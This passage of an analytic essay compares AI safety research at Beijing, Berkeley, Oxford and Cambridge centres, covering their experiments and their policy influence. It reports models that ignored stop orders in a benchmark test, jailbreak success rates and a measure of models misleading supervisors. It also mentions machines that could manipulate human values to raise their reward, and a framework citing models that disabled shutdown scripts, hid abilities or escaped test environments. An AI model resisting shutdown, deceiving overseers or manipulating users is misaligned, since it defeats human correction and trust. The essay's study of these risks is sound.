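In most AI systems, artificial neurons pass numbers to one another. In a spiking neural network they send brief pulses, as nerve cells do, so the information is in which neurons fire and when. The usual model of such a neuron follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

where V is the neuron's voltage, I the incoming current, R its electrical resistance and τ a measure of how slowly it responds. The current pushes the voltage up while the neuron leaks charge and drifts back toward its resting voltage, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and starts again from rest.

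*A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) sets the resting voltage at −75 millivolts, the threshold at −55 and τ at 20 milliseconds. With these values, a steady input with RI = 40 millivolts makes the neuron fire about every 14 milliseconds. At 30 millivolts it fires every 22 milliseconds, and below 20 it never fires.

Most networks learn by backpropagation, which traces an error at the output back through every connection. Spiking networks can use a rule that depends only on the two neurons at either end of a connection. The connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. In a version with rewards, each pair of pulses leaves a temporary trace on the connection. A later reward signal, which acts like dopamine in the brain, turns the trace into a lasting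 change.

Zeng's group collected these components in the software platform *BrainCog* (2022). It provides several kinds of spiking neuron, learning rules and models of brain areas as modules that researchers can combine. It supports functions such as perception, decision-making, reasoning, movement and social cognition. The platform is meant for simulating brains as well as for safety work.

### A bystander who knows what others can't see

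Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists test it with false-belief tasks, in which a person has to recognize that someone else doesn't know something they know. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a safety problem on a seven-by-seven grid. Two "pedestrians" and a bystander walk toward their own goals. Walls block part of their view, so the bystander may see a collision coming that a pedestrian can't.

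Its network has four main parts, each modeled on an area of the brain:

1. The first reconstructs what the pedestrian can see.
2. The second looks at the pedestrian's past moves and classifies it as reckless, experienced or cautious.
3. The third predicts its next move.
4. The fourth judges whether that move would be safe.

If it would not be safe, the bystander stops the pedestrian.

Zhao and colleagues ran 100 random trials with each type of pedestrian and compared the results with trials in which the bystander lacked this network. Reckless and experienced pedestrians had clearly fewer collisions when the bystander had it, while cautious ones did about as well either way. The paper shows these results as bar charts without exact counts, but it gives the bystander's average score, which was 35.93 with reckless pedestrians and 37.76 with cautious ones. The bystander started with 50 points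 and lost 3 for each step and 10 for helping. If its walks otherwise took equally long, the difference in scores implies about 18 more interventions per 100 trials with reckless pedestrians, so it was not simply stopping everyone.

The experiment shows that inferring another agent's false belief can prevent accidents. It doesn't show that spiking neurons or the imitation of brain areas are needed, because the researchers didn't test an ordinary network on the same task. They also defined collisions as the danger and gave the bystander a fixed rule to step in whenever it predicted one, so the bystander didn't decide for itself that collisions are bad.

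### The child in the water vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attempt to give an agent a motive to help. Its grid world draws on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen into it. The agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. The game neither rewards it for freeing a person from a vat nor penalizes it for smashing an empty one.

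The agent's motives come from imagined goals. The program generates many random reward functions, and for each one the agent learns from experience how much it could earn from any position. An agent that walks into a vat can't get out again, so being in a vat is worth little under almost any goal. The agent then combines three quantities:

R_total = (R_env − αR_nse + βR_emp) / ((α + β)/2)

R_env is the game's own reward. R_nse is a penalty for side effects, equal to the agent's average loss across the imagined goals from taking an action instead of doing nothing. R_emp, the empathy term, is the average change in the other person's prospects, which the agent estimates by putting itself in that person's position. The weights α and β set how much R_nse and R_emp matter.

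For example, suppose both weights are 10, and smashing a vat lowers the agent's own imagined prospects by 1 and raises a trapped person's by 5. The total is (−0.01 − 10 + 50)/10, or about 4, so the agent smashes the vat. If the vat is empty, the total is about −1, so the agent goes around it.

Tong and colleagues tried each combination of these rewards in six layouts. The method is a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when it uses only the game's reward.

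| Layout and measure | Game's reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, nobody trapped: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Simple, person trapped on the direct route: people rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person trapped off to the side: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped, nobody trapped: vats left intact | 49.9% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 66.6% |
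| C-shaped, person trapped: people rescued | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Rescue requires a detour: people rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The second row shows the risk of judging morality by behavior. The standard algorithm rescued almost everyone, but only because the vat was in its way. When the person was off to the side, it rescued nobody. An earlier method, Empathy DQN, similarly rescued people close to its route but did poorly when it had to take a detour.

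The full method solves that problem, but the result in the fourth row is less impressive than the paper suggests. In this layout, the agent still smashed a third of the vats on average, although nobody was in them, perhaps because some training runs succeeded and others failed. Tong and colleagues nevertheless describe the agent as going around the vats and mark the method as avoiding side effects in all six layouts.

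The agent's empathy is also narrow. It assumes that whatever increases its own options would be good for someone else, without finding out what that person wants. This works when a child is drowning, but the agent would also pull someone out of a vat they were bathing in. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't require the agent to understand morality, and that its world is much simpler than real social life.

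The method also worked when they replaced the network's ordinary neurons with spiking ones, so it is compatible with Zeng's brain-inspired approach but doesn't depend on it. The helpful behavior comes mainly from the reward formula, which any reinforcement learning system could use.

### Zeng's proposal for co-alignment

The 2025 co-alignment paper cites the vat experiment as an early step in a larger plan. In the paper, Zeng and colleagues explain how they would combine outside oversight with inner empathy. For the oversight, automated tools would test an AI's values, examine its internal workings to find the cause of any mismatch, and correct it, while people made the final decisions. The safeguards would change as AI became more capable and human values changed.

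The inside part is needed because an AI that follows rules without understanding them may comply only on the surface, and fail in situations that nobody foresaw. This part would develop in stages. An AI would first acquire a sense of self, including an awareness of the effects of its actions. Next it would learn to distinguish its own point of view from other people's and to empathize with them. Moral intuition and then moral reasoning would grow out of this. The paper models these stages on the evolution of morality in mammals, which it traces from care for offspring to care for mates, relatives and larger groups. The vat agent has a very simple version of the middle stage.

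Zeng and colleagues criticize existing methods, including assistance games, for relying only on human feedback and fixed guidelines. This is partly unfair to Berkeley, because in an assistance game the machine's reward depends on what the person really wants, and the person's actions are only evidence of it. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this the main advantage of assistance games over reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings, because that method can reward a system for fooling its raters.

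A better criticism is that θ never changes in the basic assistance game. What real people want changes, partly because of the technology they use, and Zeng wants human and machine values to develop together. But if θ can change, a machine can increase its reward by changing what the person wants. In the paperclip example, the robot can get a reward of at most 50 when the person has θ = 0.52. If it could persuade that person to care only about paperclips, it could get 90.

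Co-alignment therefore needs a way to distinguish moral progress from manipulation, and Zeng and colleagues don't provide one. The algorithms they mention for tracking and predicting moral progress could show where people's values are heading, but not whether the change is for the better or whether the AI caused it.

The proposal also leaves unclear who would settle a disagreement. If people keep the final decision, the AI only advises them on their values, but if they don't, the main safeguard is gone. The paper contains no experiments of its own. It says that only AGI or superintelligence could design values together with people, so the most distinctive part of the proposal can't be tested on less capable systems.

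### Where the values come from

In the Berkeley models, all the values belong to the person. The machine's only aim is to satisfy them, and it learns about them from the person's behavior. This assumes that what people do is a reasonable guide to what is good for them, which is doubtful for a gambler who can't stop. The basic game also has only one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending it to groups whose members want different things, but the machine would then need a rule for whose wishes count, and it can't learn that rule by watching people.

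In the Beijing experiments, the values come from the designers and from the machine's own experience. Zhao and colleagues decided that collisions were bad, and Tong and colleagues decided how to weigh a person's prospects against a broken vat. Their agent used its own prospects to estimate the person's. The machine can't form or revise a moral value in either experiment, though Zeng hopes more advanced AI will.

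A machine built on Berkeley's approach can misread what someone does, while one built on Beijing's can wrongly assume that others are like itself. The two approaches could be combined. Empathy of the kind in the vat experiment would give a robot a reasonable first guess about a stranger, and an assistance game would let it correct that guess once the stranger acted.

Berkeley has the stronger evidence so far. Its researchers have proved theorems about when a machine should defer or can safely learn by asking, and have run an experiment with real people. The Beijing experiments have clear comparisons, and the vat study measures the effect of each component, but simple programs stand in for people in all of them, and the Beijing researchers offer no comparable proofs. But Tong and colleagues tested a situation where helping someone means doing irreversible damage, which Berkeley's Minecraft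 game leaves out.

### Evidence from large language models

Neither approach has been shown to make a current large language model safer. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a way to use assistance games in training language models but have not carried it out. Tong and colleagues mention language models only as a tool for future work on their vat agent.

Beijing's work on language models has instead concentrated on testing other organizations' systems. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models for Beijing-AISI and Zeng's other centers. Their tests cover 94 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to self-replication, and many use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

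One test, which closely resembles the off-switch problem, measures how often a model continues a task after a human has told it to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 2% of the time and Llama 3.3 22%. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale did it every time. The table also lists 0.11 for a Qwen model and 0.09 for a Kimi model, which are probably fractions meaning 11% and 9%.

Tong and colleagues see the failures as dangerous "goal fixation". The results show that stronger models don't automatically obey an order to stop, but a failure rate of exactly 100% could also mean that a model didn't recognize the test's message as a real order. The test also can't show whether certainty about the goal caused the failures, so it neither confirms nor refutes the Berkeley theory. Models released since then may behave differently.

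Some of the suite's other measures are harder to interpret. The suite uses GPQA, an existing set of very difficult questions, to test whether a model misleads people who can't check its work. GPT-4o had a violation rate of 98% on this measure, and most other models had rates of about 75% or more. A wrong answer to a hard question may come from ignorance, so these figures are poor evidence that a model is evading supervision.

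The suite's designers also see a conflict between reasoning ability and safety. On basic harmful-content tests with jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time against the standard DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.33% of the time against Speciale, which its developers optimized for long reasoning. But the rate fell from 33.07% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.73% for its successor, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Speciale may simply have had less safety training, and one pair of models can't show that better reasoning makes a system less safe.

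The interruption test would be a useful check on Berkeley's theory if it were used to compare a language model trained through an assistance game with an otherwise similar model trained on human ratings. No such comparison has turned up.

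## Whom the centers have influenced

A proof about off switches or an index of national policies matters outside its field only if somebody uses it. A research center can influence others through its ideas, the people it trains, the organizations it starts and the policies it changes, and each kind of influence needs separate evidence.

| Kind of influence | What would show it | What is not enough |
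|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Outsiders use the center's concept or method in their own work | Many citations, since people also cite work that they misread or reject |
| People | Former staff or students do work elsewhere that grew out of their time at the center | A list of impressive later employers |
| Organizations | The center's staff, plans or money went into a new body that works on its own | A partnership agreement |
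| Policy | A government or company made a decision it would probably not have made without the center | A committee seat, a talk to officials or a minister's praise |

Sandberg gives an example of how citations can mislead. In an Oxford program that grew out of FHI's interest in future technology, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg calls the figure "widely cited (and misunderstood)". Many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment, but Frey and Osborne were estimating how many jobs machines might become technically able to do.

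Policy influence is the easiest kind to exaggerate. A committee seat gives a researcher the chance to affect a decision but doesn't show that they did. Better evidence would be a proposal the researcher made before the decision that recognizably reappears in the final text. Even then, another member may have had the same idea, and officials rarely explain where a sentence came from.

### FHI's concepts and offshoots

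Sandberg credits FHI with inventing a dozen concepts that are now common in discussions of humanity's future. One is the information hazard, which is true information that could do harm if it spread, such as the recipe for a virus. FHI researchers helped other organizations write policies for handling such information.

Another is the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the same dangerous recipe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would do more good than harm. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty equally careful laboratories, it is 64%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas concluded that people in this position should defer more to the group's judgement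 or, preferably, build institutions that can decide for all of them.

Some of the ideas on this list predate FHI. Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002, and according to Sandberg's own notes, "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, comes from the same paper. FHI gave researchers a place to work on these ideas for nineteen years. CLAI's researchers built their definition of existential risk on Bostrom's scheme, and surveys of AI experts about the future of their field, which FHI began in 2011, are now routine.

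FHI trained people through its two-year program for young researchers and its doctoral scholarships. Sandberg credits one alumnus, Jason Matheny, with starting the forecasting tournaments that led to "superforecasting", the study of unusually accurate forecasters. Members of the AI governance team went into companies and government. Allan Dafoe, who founded the team, moved to Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It is hard to say how much of this FHI caused, because it looked for people who already cared about its questions, and some of them would have found similar jobs without it.

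FHI's most important offshoot is its governance team, which became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2021 and has continued for more than two years since FHI closed. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as the organization's most productive year for research and announces plans for a larger staff in Washington. FHI also helped start projects it did not control. LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, grew out of FHI's group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of CSER.

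FHI's most direct policy achievement was getting its ideas into official publications. Toby Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risk and future generations, and wrote about existential risk for the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. The report shows that a UN agency found the subject worth explaining to governments, but not that any government acted differently as a result.

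### CSER and Cambridge's second center

CSER's largest offshoot is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER developed the proposal with CRASSH, Cambridge's research center for the humanities and social sciences, and the Leverhulme Trust funded the new center with £10 million. Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, became its first director. The center was independent of CSER from the start, but the two shared interests and staff, including Ó hÉigeartaigh.

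This overlap makes it difficult to divide the credit. Every few years British universities submit case studies of the effects of their research to a national assessment that helps decide their funding. For the 2021 assessment Cambridge submitted *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, which attributes the research to the Leverhulme Centre and names Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh among the researchers. A public summary with the same title credits the center's research and lobbying with prompting governments and AI businesses around the world to introduce new measures. The university had a financial reason to describe these effects generously. If the description is right, CSER deserves some credit for helping to create the center, but not for each measure.

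CSER's work on British risk planning shows how hard it is to trace a policy to one source. *Future Proof*, the 2021 report by researchers from CSER, FHI and elsewhere, recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer. At the end of 2022 the government announced a new Head of Resilience, a post with some of the same duties. But the House of Lords committee on risk planning had also asked for a chief risk officer. Martin Rees sat on that committee, so CSER had a part in both recommendations. The pandemic had also given ministers their own reasons to act. CSER and FHI seem to have helped make the case for the change, but it is unclear whether Britain would have made it without them.

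### CHAI's former students and Russell's diplomacy

CHAI's influence is mostly technical. Researchers outside Berkeley have extended the off-switch game to other kinds of human error and to repeated decisions, and have pointed out where its assumptions fail. These extensions and critiques are better evidence of influence than a citation count, because the researchers had to understand the model to change it. Zeng's co-alignment paper, which criticizes assistance games, is weaker evidence. It shows that the Beijing group thinks Berkeley's approach is worth answering, but not that the group uses it.

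Several of CHAI's former students have continued working on its subject at other institutions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the paper on assistance games, started a research group at MIT. Rohin Shah went to DeepMind to work on alignment, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original investigators, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The former students are a stronger example of a center training researchers than most of FHI's alumni, because they learned their methods at Berkeley and kept working on closely related problems.

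Berkeley influences government policy partly through its ties to China. Berkeley's Stuart Russell is a founding member of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The other founders are Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the fifth meeting dealt with large-scale harm from attacks that use AI.

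*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, describes how international contacts made AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. It includes the October 2023 joint statement from the first IDAIS meeting among the steps that led to a Chinese counterpart of the British and American safety institutes, and Yao became one of its leaders. Russell therefore had some part in the institute's origins, though he was one participant among many, and the 2023 British summit on AI safety probably mattered more. CHAI's formal models had no evident role.

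### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing centers' best-known document is the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of May 2019, whose drafting Zeng led. Seven of its fifteen short principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Under these principles, developers should serve humanity's overall interests, respect privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, control risks, and share the benefits of AI widely. Users should have given informed consent and be able to withdraw their data. Governments and companies should be careful about replacing human workers and cooperate internationally to avoid a "malicious AI race". The last principle, on long-term planning, contains the clause on AGI and superintelligence.

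BAAI released the principles together with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance whose members included China's three largest internet companies, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. These organizations did most of Beijing's leading AI research. However, endorsement committed them to little, because the principles were voluntary and nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories followed them.

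*Various Chinese actors have tackled AI ethics issues* (2023), a timeline by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, shows that the document appeared around the same time as other codes from companies and government bodies, the country's first civil lawsuit over facial recognition, and a public backlash against a face-swapping video app. Chinese officials would have had reasons to publish ethical principles even without Zeng's.

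An expert committee of the science ministry published eight national principles on 17 June 2019, only 23 days after the Beijing principles came out. MERICS called the national principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics to date. Zeng sat on the committee and, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was one of the main drafters.

The Beijing principles call for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and for planning to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. The national principles similarly call for continuous research on the potential risks of "more advanced" AI in the future, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. Zeng had compared AI codes of that period, found that few mentioned the subject, and recommended that more of them do so.

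This is the best evidence that Zeng influenced policy. He had already made the proposal, he helped write the official text, and that text contains a recognizable version of the proposal. It isn't proof, because the committee had other members and the drafting of the two texts probably overlapped, so the wording could have passed in either direction. The official clause omits the proposal's mentions of superintelligence and nature, which suggests that the committee would accept Zeng's concern about the long term but not his way of describing it.

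The clause may also correct the usual chronology. Singer and colleagues date the first significant appearance of catastrophic AI risk in Chinese policy to 2021, when the ministry's ethical norms said that AI must always remain under human control. A milder concern with future AI had appeared in official language two years earlier. Neither text quickly led to binding rules on these risks. China's regulations of 2021 to 2023 dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and Singer and colleagues describe the government's main worry as politically sensitive content.

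### Zeng's seats at the UN, UNESCO and the WHO

Zeng has been more prominent in international bodies than any other member of the Beijing centers. He joined expert groups on AI ethics at UNESCO and on AI in healthcare at the World Health Organization, and then joined the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. He also sat on the expert panel that advised the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific review that Bengio led after the British summit.

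UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the WHO published guidance on AI in health the same year. The UN advisory body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. Zeng can fairly claim to have taken part in this work. But the UN body had 39 members, including another Chinese scholar, Zhang Linghan, and for years before it met, academics had been proposing a scientific panel for AI modeled on the one for climate change.

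One phrase in the 2020 draft of UNESCO's recommendation may have come from Zeng, a member of the expert group that wrote it, but it is hard to be sure. The draft listed "living in harmony and peace" among its basic values. Zeng had promoted harmony as an ideal for AI since at least 2018, but the phrase could equally have come from members who had in mind the African philosophy of Ubuntu, or from no one in particular, since UN documents often mention harmony and peace. Governments then negotiated the text, and the final version dropped the word "harmony" and changed the value to living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

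Zeng's speech to the Security Council has influenced the Western debate over whether China would agree to limits on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, quotes it in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). People who argue that China would never agree to limits now have to explain away a Chinese scientist who warned the Council of extinction. But the speech is weaker evidence about China than it appears, since Zeng told the Council he was giving his personal view.

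### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The contest to represent China on AI safety best shows Zeng's position inside the country. After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups wanted to become China's equivalent. In June 2024 Zeng announced a Chinese AI Safety Network. In a talk at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly comparable to a safety institute. Beijing-AISI opened the same month, and Shanghai had started a similar organization in July.

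The official answer came in February 2025 at an event beside the AI summit in Paris. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of eight existing institutions, and its main task so far has been to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. According to DigiChina, the members are:

- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
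- the China Center for Information Industry Development
- the Institute of Automation
- Peking University
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University

The association's founding document calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It goes further than the French and Indian safety institutes, which opened at about the same time without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. But the association has few resources for pursuing these aims. When Singer and colleagues compared it with Britain's institute, it had no staff or budget of its own and a website only in English, while the British institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

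The network's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Literally translated, the Chinese name is "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the same name that was on Zeng's slide five months before the launch. He may have supplied the name, or he may have known about an official plan and described it early, and either would mean he was close to the project.

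Zeng did not become a central figure in the association. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and Tsinghua's institute for AI governance hosted the launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua, presented the association to the foreign press. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor, advises the State Council. AI Frontiers names seven of the leaders on the association's website and lists Zeng last.

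Beijing-AISI is not on the list of members, but neither is the new Shanghai organization, so the government may simply have preferred established national institutions to recent city ones. There was also little need to include both of Zeng's employers. As a result, Zeng took part through the Institute of Automation, an older and much larger body that he did not run, rather than through the institute he had built for AI safety. His move to Renmin University in 2026 may have weakened that connection, because Renmin was not one of the eight founding members.

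Other signs suggest that Zeng is a respected adviser but not the main one. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, not Zeng, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session on AI, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes. One briefing proves little, and Singer and colleagues do profile Zeng as one of the association's four builders. But their account of how AI safety gained ground in Beijing attributes most of the political influence to the three from Tsinghua. Zeng took up the subject early and has been outspoken, which may have helped the others by making it familiar. His interest in the rights of future machines may also have made him seem too eccentric to put in charge.

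The Chinese government has since become much more explicit about loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, makes preventing it one of five principles. The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems, and warns that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee. Zeng has raised similar concerns, and the shutdown cases resemble the problem that CHAI modeled in 2016. However, no source connects the framework with either center, and the incidents it describes would be enough on their own to alarm a cybersecurity committee. The principles include Zeng's concern about loss of control, which almost everyone else in the field shares, but they call innovation the first priority and human control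 the goal, and do not mention symbiosis.

### Work between Cambridge and Beijing

Cambridge is connected to Zeng's group through the Leverhulme Centre, an offshoot of CSER. On 4 November 2019, the Leverhulme Centre and the Institute of Automation opened the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing, with Price and Zeng as directors. An official from the British embassy and another from the Chinese science ministry's AI research center attended the opening. Ó hÉigeartaigh took over from Price in 2021.

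The joint China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance said in *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019) that its purpose was to link "Eastern and Western wisdom" about AI. Its website lists only seven highlights between 2019 and 2021: workshops, talks, a policy dialogue, a translation series and one joint publication. All six research fellows worked at the Institute of Automation. The center seems to have been more a way for two groups of scholars to meet regularly than a research center.

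The joint publication is *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Zeng and Zhe Liu. CSER presents it as a response to talk of an AI race between superpowers with irreconcilable values, which the five scholars feared would lead countries to spend too little on safety. Their argument has three steps:

1. Mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding more often than people suppose, and less often from real disagreement about values.
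2. Countries can cooperate on some parts of AI without agreeing on all of them.
3. People can agree on a practical rule while justifying it by different principles.

They concluded that academics should translate important documents, exchange researchers and study the differences together. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acted on this the next year by founding the translation series.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an English reader may take a Chinese document about protecting computer networks for one about runaway AI, or the reverse. A good translator can fix that, but some differences remain after translation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the *anquan* of their systems, which for the government largely means keeping them from producing politically sensitive content. A Western reader who understands the rule may object to it more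 strongly than one who doesn't.

The second and third steps are more convincing. Governments that disagree about censorship can still agree that no machine should launch nuclear weapons, as the American and Chinese presidents did in 2024. The paper is therefore most persuasive about existential risk, which threatens every government, and least persuasive about surveillance or speech.

The collaboration has continued among the same network of scholars, but in a larger and much more official setting. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh now lead a program on AI safety and governance for the World Internet Conference, the Beijing-based organization that publishes their joint reports. World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists 24 member organizations, nearly all of them Chinese, including the three state telephone companies, the website of the *People's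 Daily* and the country's internet registry. It still lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-director of the China-UK center, and two of that center's fellows, Pascale Fung and Duan Weiwen, are among the program's twelve invited experts.

In November 2025 the two men presented the program's first report at the conference's annual summit in Wuzhen. China Daily (2025) describes a plan for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its center, based on "a community with a shared future for humankind". That phrase is Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogan, and China usually prefers to work through the UN. The newspaper adds that experts "unanimously acknowledged" the report's constructiveness, though such agreement is unusual among scholars.

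A second report followed a year later. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2026, more than fifty people, including staff from the OECD, UNESCO, Huawei and the AI company MiniMax, discussed its outline. World Internet Conference (2026) announced that it would start an annual series. The finished report contains less diplomatic language and more evidence than the first, though its writing group had no members from Cambridge.

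The joint work has lasted seven years, an achievement given the pandemic and the sharp decline in relations between China and the West. Its effects on policy are harder to find. The reports give Chinese officials a foreign co-author for positions they already held, and give Ó hÉigeartaigh an audience of Chinese companies and agencies that few Western safety researchers can reach. The exchange would look well worth the effort if the 2026 report led one of those companies to start reporting its AI accidents.

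### Import, tradition or showcase?

Outsiders could see the Beijing centers as an import of Western ideas about existential risk, as a tradition of their own, or as a showcase that the Chinese state maintains for foreign visitors.

Much of the record fits the view that the Beijing centers imported their ideas about AI risk from the West. CLAI took its definition of existential risk from Bostrom, Beijing-AISI took its English abbreviation from the British and American institutes, and Zeng signed warnings that Western organizations had written. The 2025 association followed the same pattern, and Singer and colleagues treat it as an example of how ideas about AI safety can spread from one political system to another without a treaty. Gal, a technology adviser at the UN and associate of the Leverhulme Centre, found that Chinese and foreign concerns about AI ethics were very similar.

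Similar concerns can arise independently, however. Anyone who builds face recognition will run into questions about privacy, and Singer and colleagues report that some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s, before the international summits. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the national principles that Zeng helped to write with those of the European Union's expert group, and argues that principles that look the same may come from different traditions and serve different goals. Borrowing from abroad explains the Beijing centers' vocabulary better than it explains how they use it.

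Zeng's idea of symbiosis is the main evidence for a separate tradition. Neither Oxford nor Berkeley proposed that people must improve themselves so that a superintelligence will find them worth protecting, and the vat experiment shows that the idea can lead to technical work. A tradition also needs people other than its founder to take up the idea. Two of the joint center's research fellows, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun, wrote the symbiosis principles with Zeng, and Lu has stayed with his projects since 2018, but they are students and colleagues working under him. The philosopher Xia, who reached a similar position at another university, is a better sign that the idea can take hold outside Zeng's group.

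The association held a panel on "The Harmonious Future of AI and Humanity" at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025. The title is weak evidence of Zeng's influence, because Chinese governments have favored the word "harmony" for two decades, and the first of the 2019 national principles is "harmony and friendliness". Symbiosis is so far one group's distinctive theory. It could become a tradition if people outside the group develop it, and especially if they criticize it, as researchers elsewhere have done with the off-switch game.

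Strong evidence supports the view that the association is a showcase. It deals mostly with foreigners, has published little in Chinese and does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it chiefly to have a voice in international discussions. The World Internet Conference reports, with their official slogans, also fit this view. The association and the reports would both be useful to a Chinese government that wants to look responsible without slowing its companies down.

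It fits Zeng's own centers less well. Beijing-AISI is outside the association, and its published tests include some very poor results for a DeepSeek model, which a body meant only to impress foreigners would be unlikely to publicize. The brain-inspired work began long before foreign governments cared about AI safety, and much of it is too technical to be useful to diplomats. Singer and colleagues also believe the experts behind the association are sincere, even though the government had other motives for supporting them.

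The evidence so far suggests that Beijing's centers took the problem they study largely from the West, and that their answer to it is largely Zeng's. The state has found the diplomatic side of their work more useful than that answer. It is not yet clear whether it will let the work constrain Chinese companies. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. In summer 2025 some of them, but not DeepSeek, repeated the commitments in slightly stronger form under the association's name. AI Frontiers reported that, by October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.
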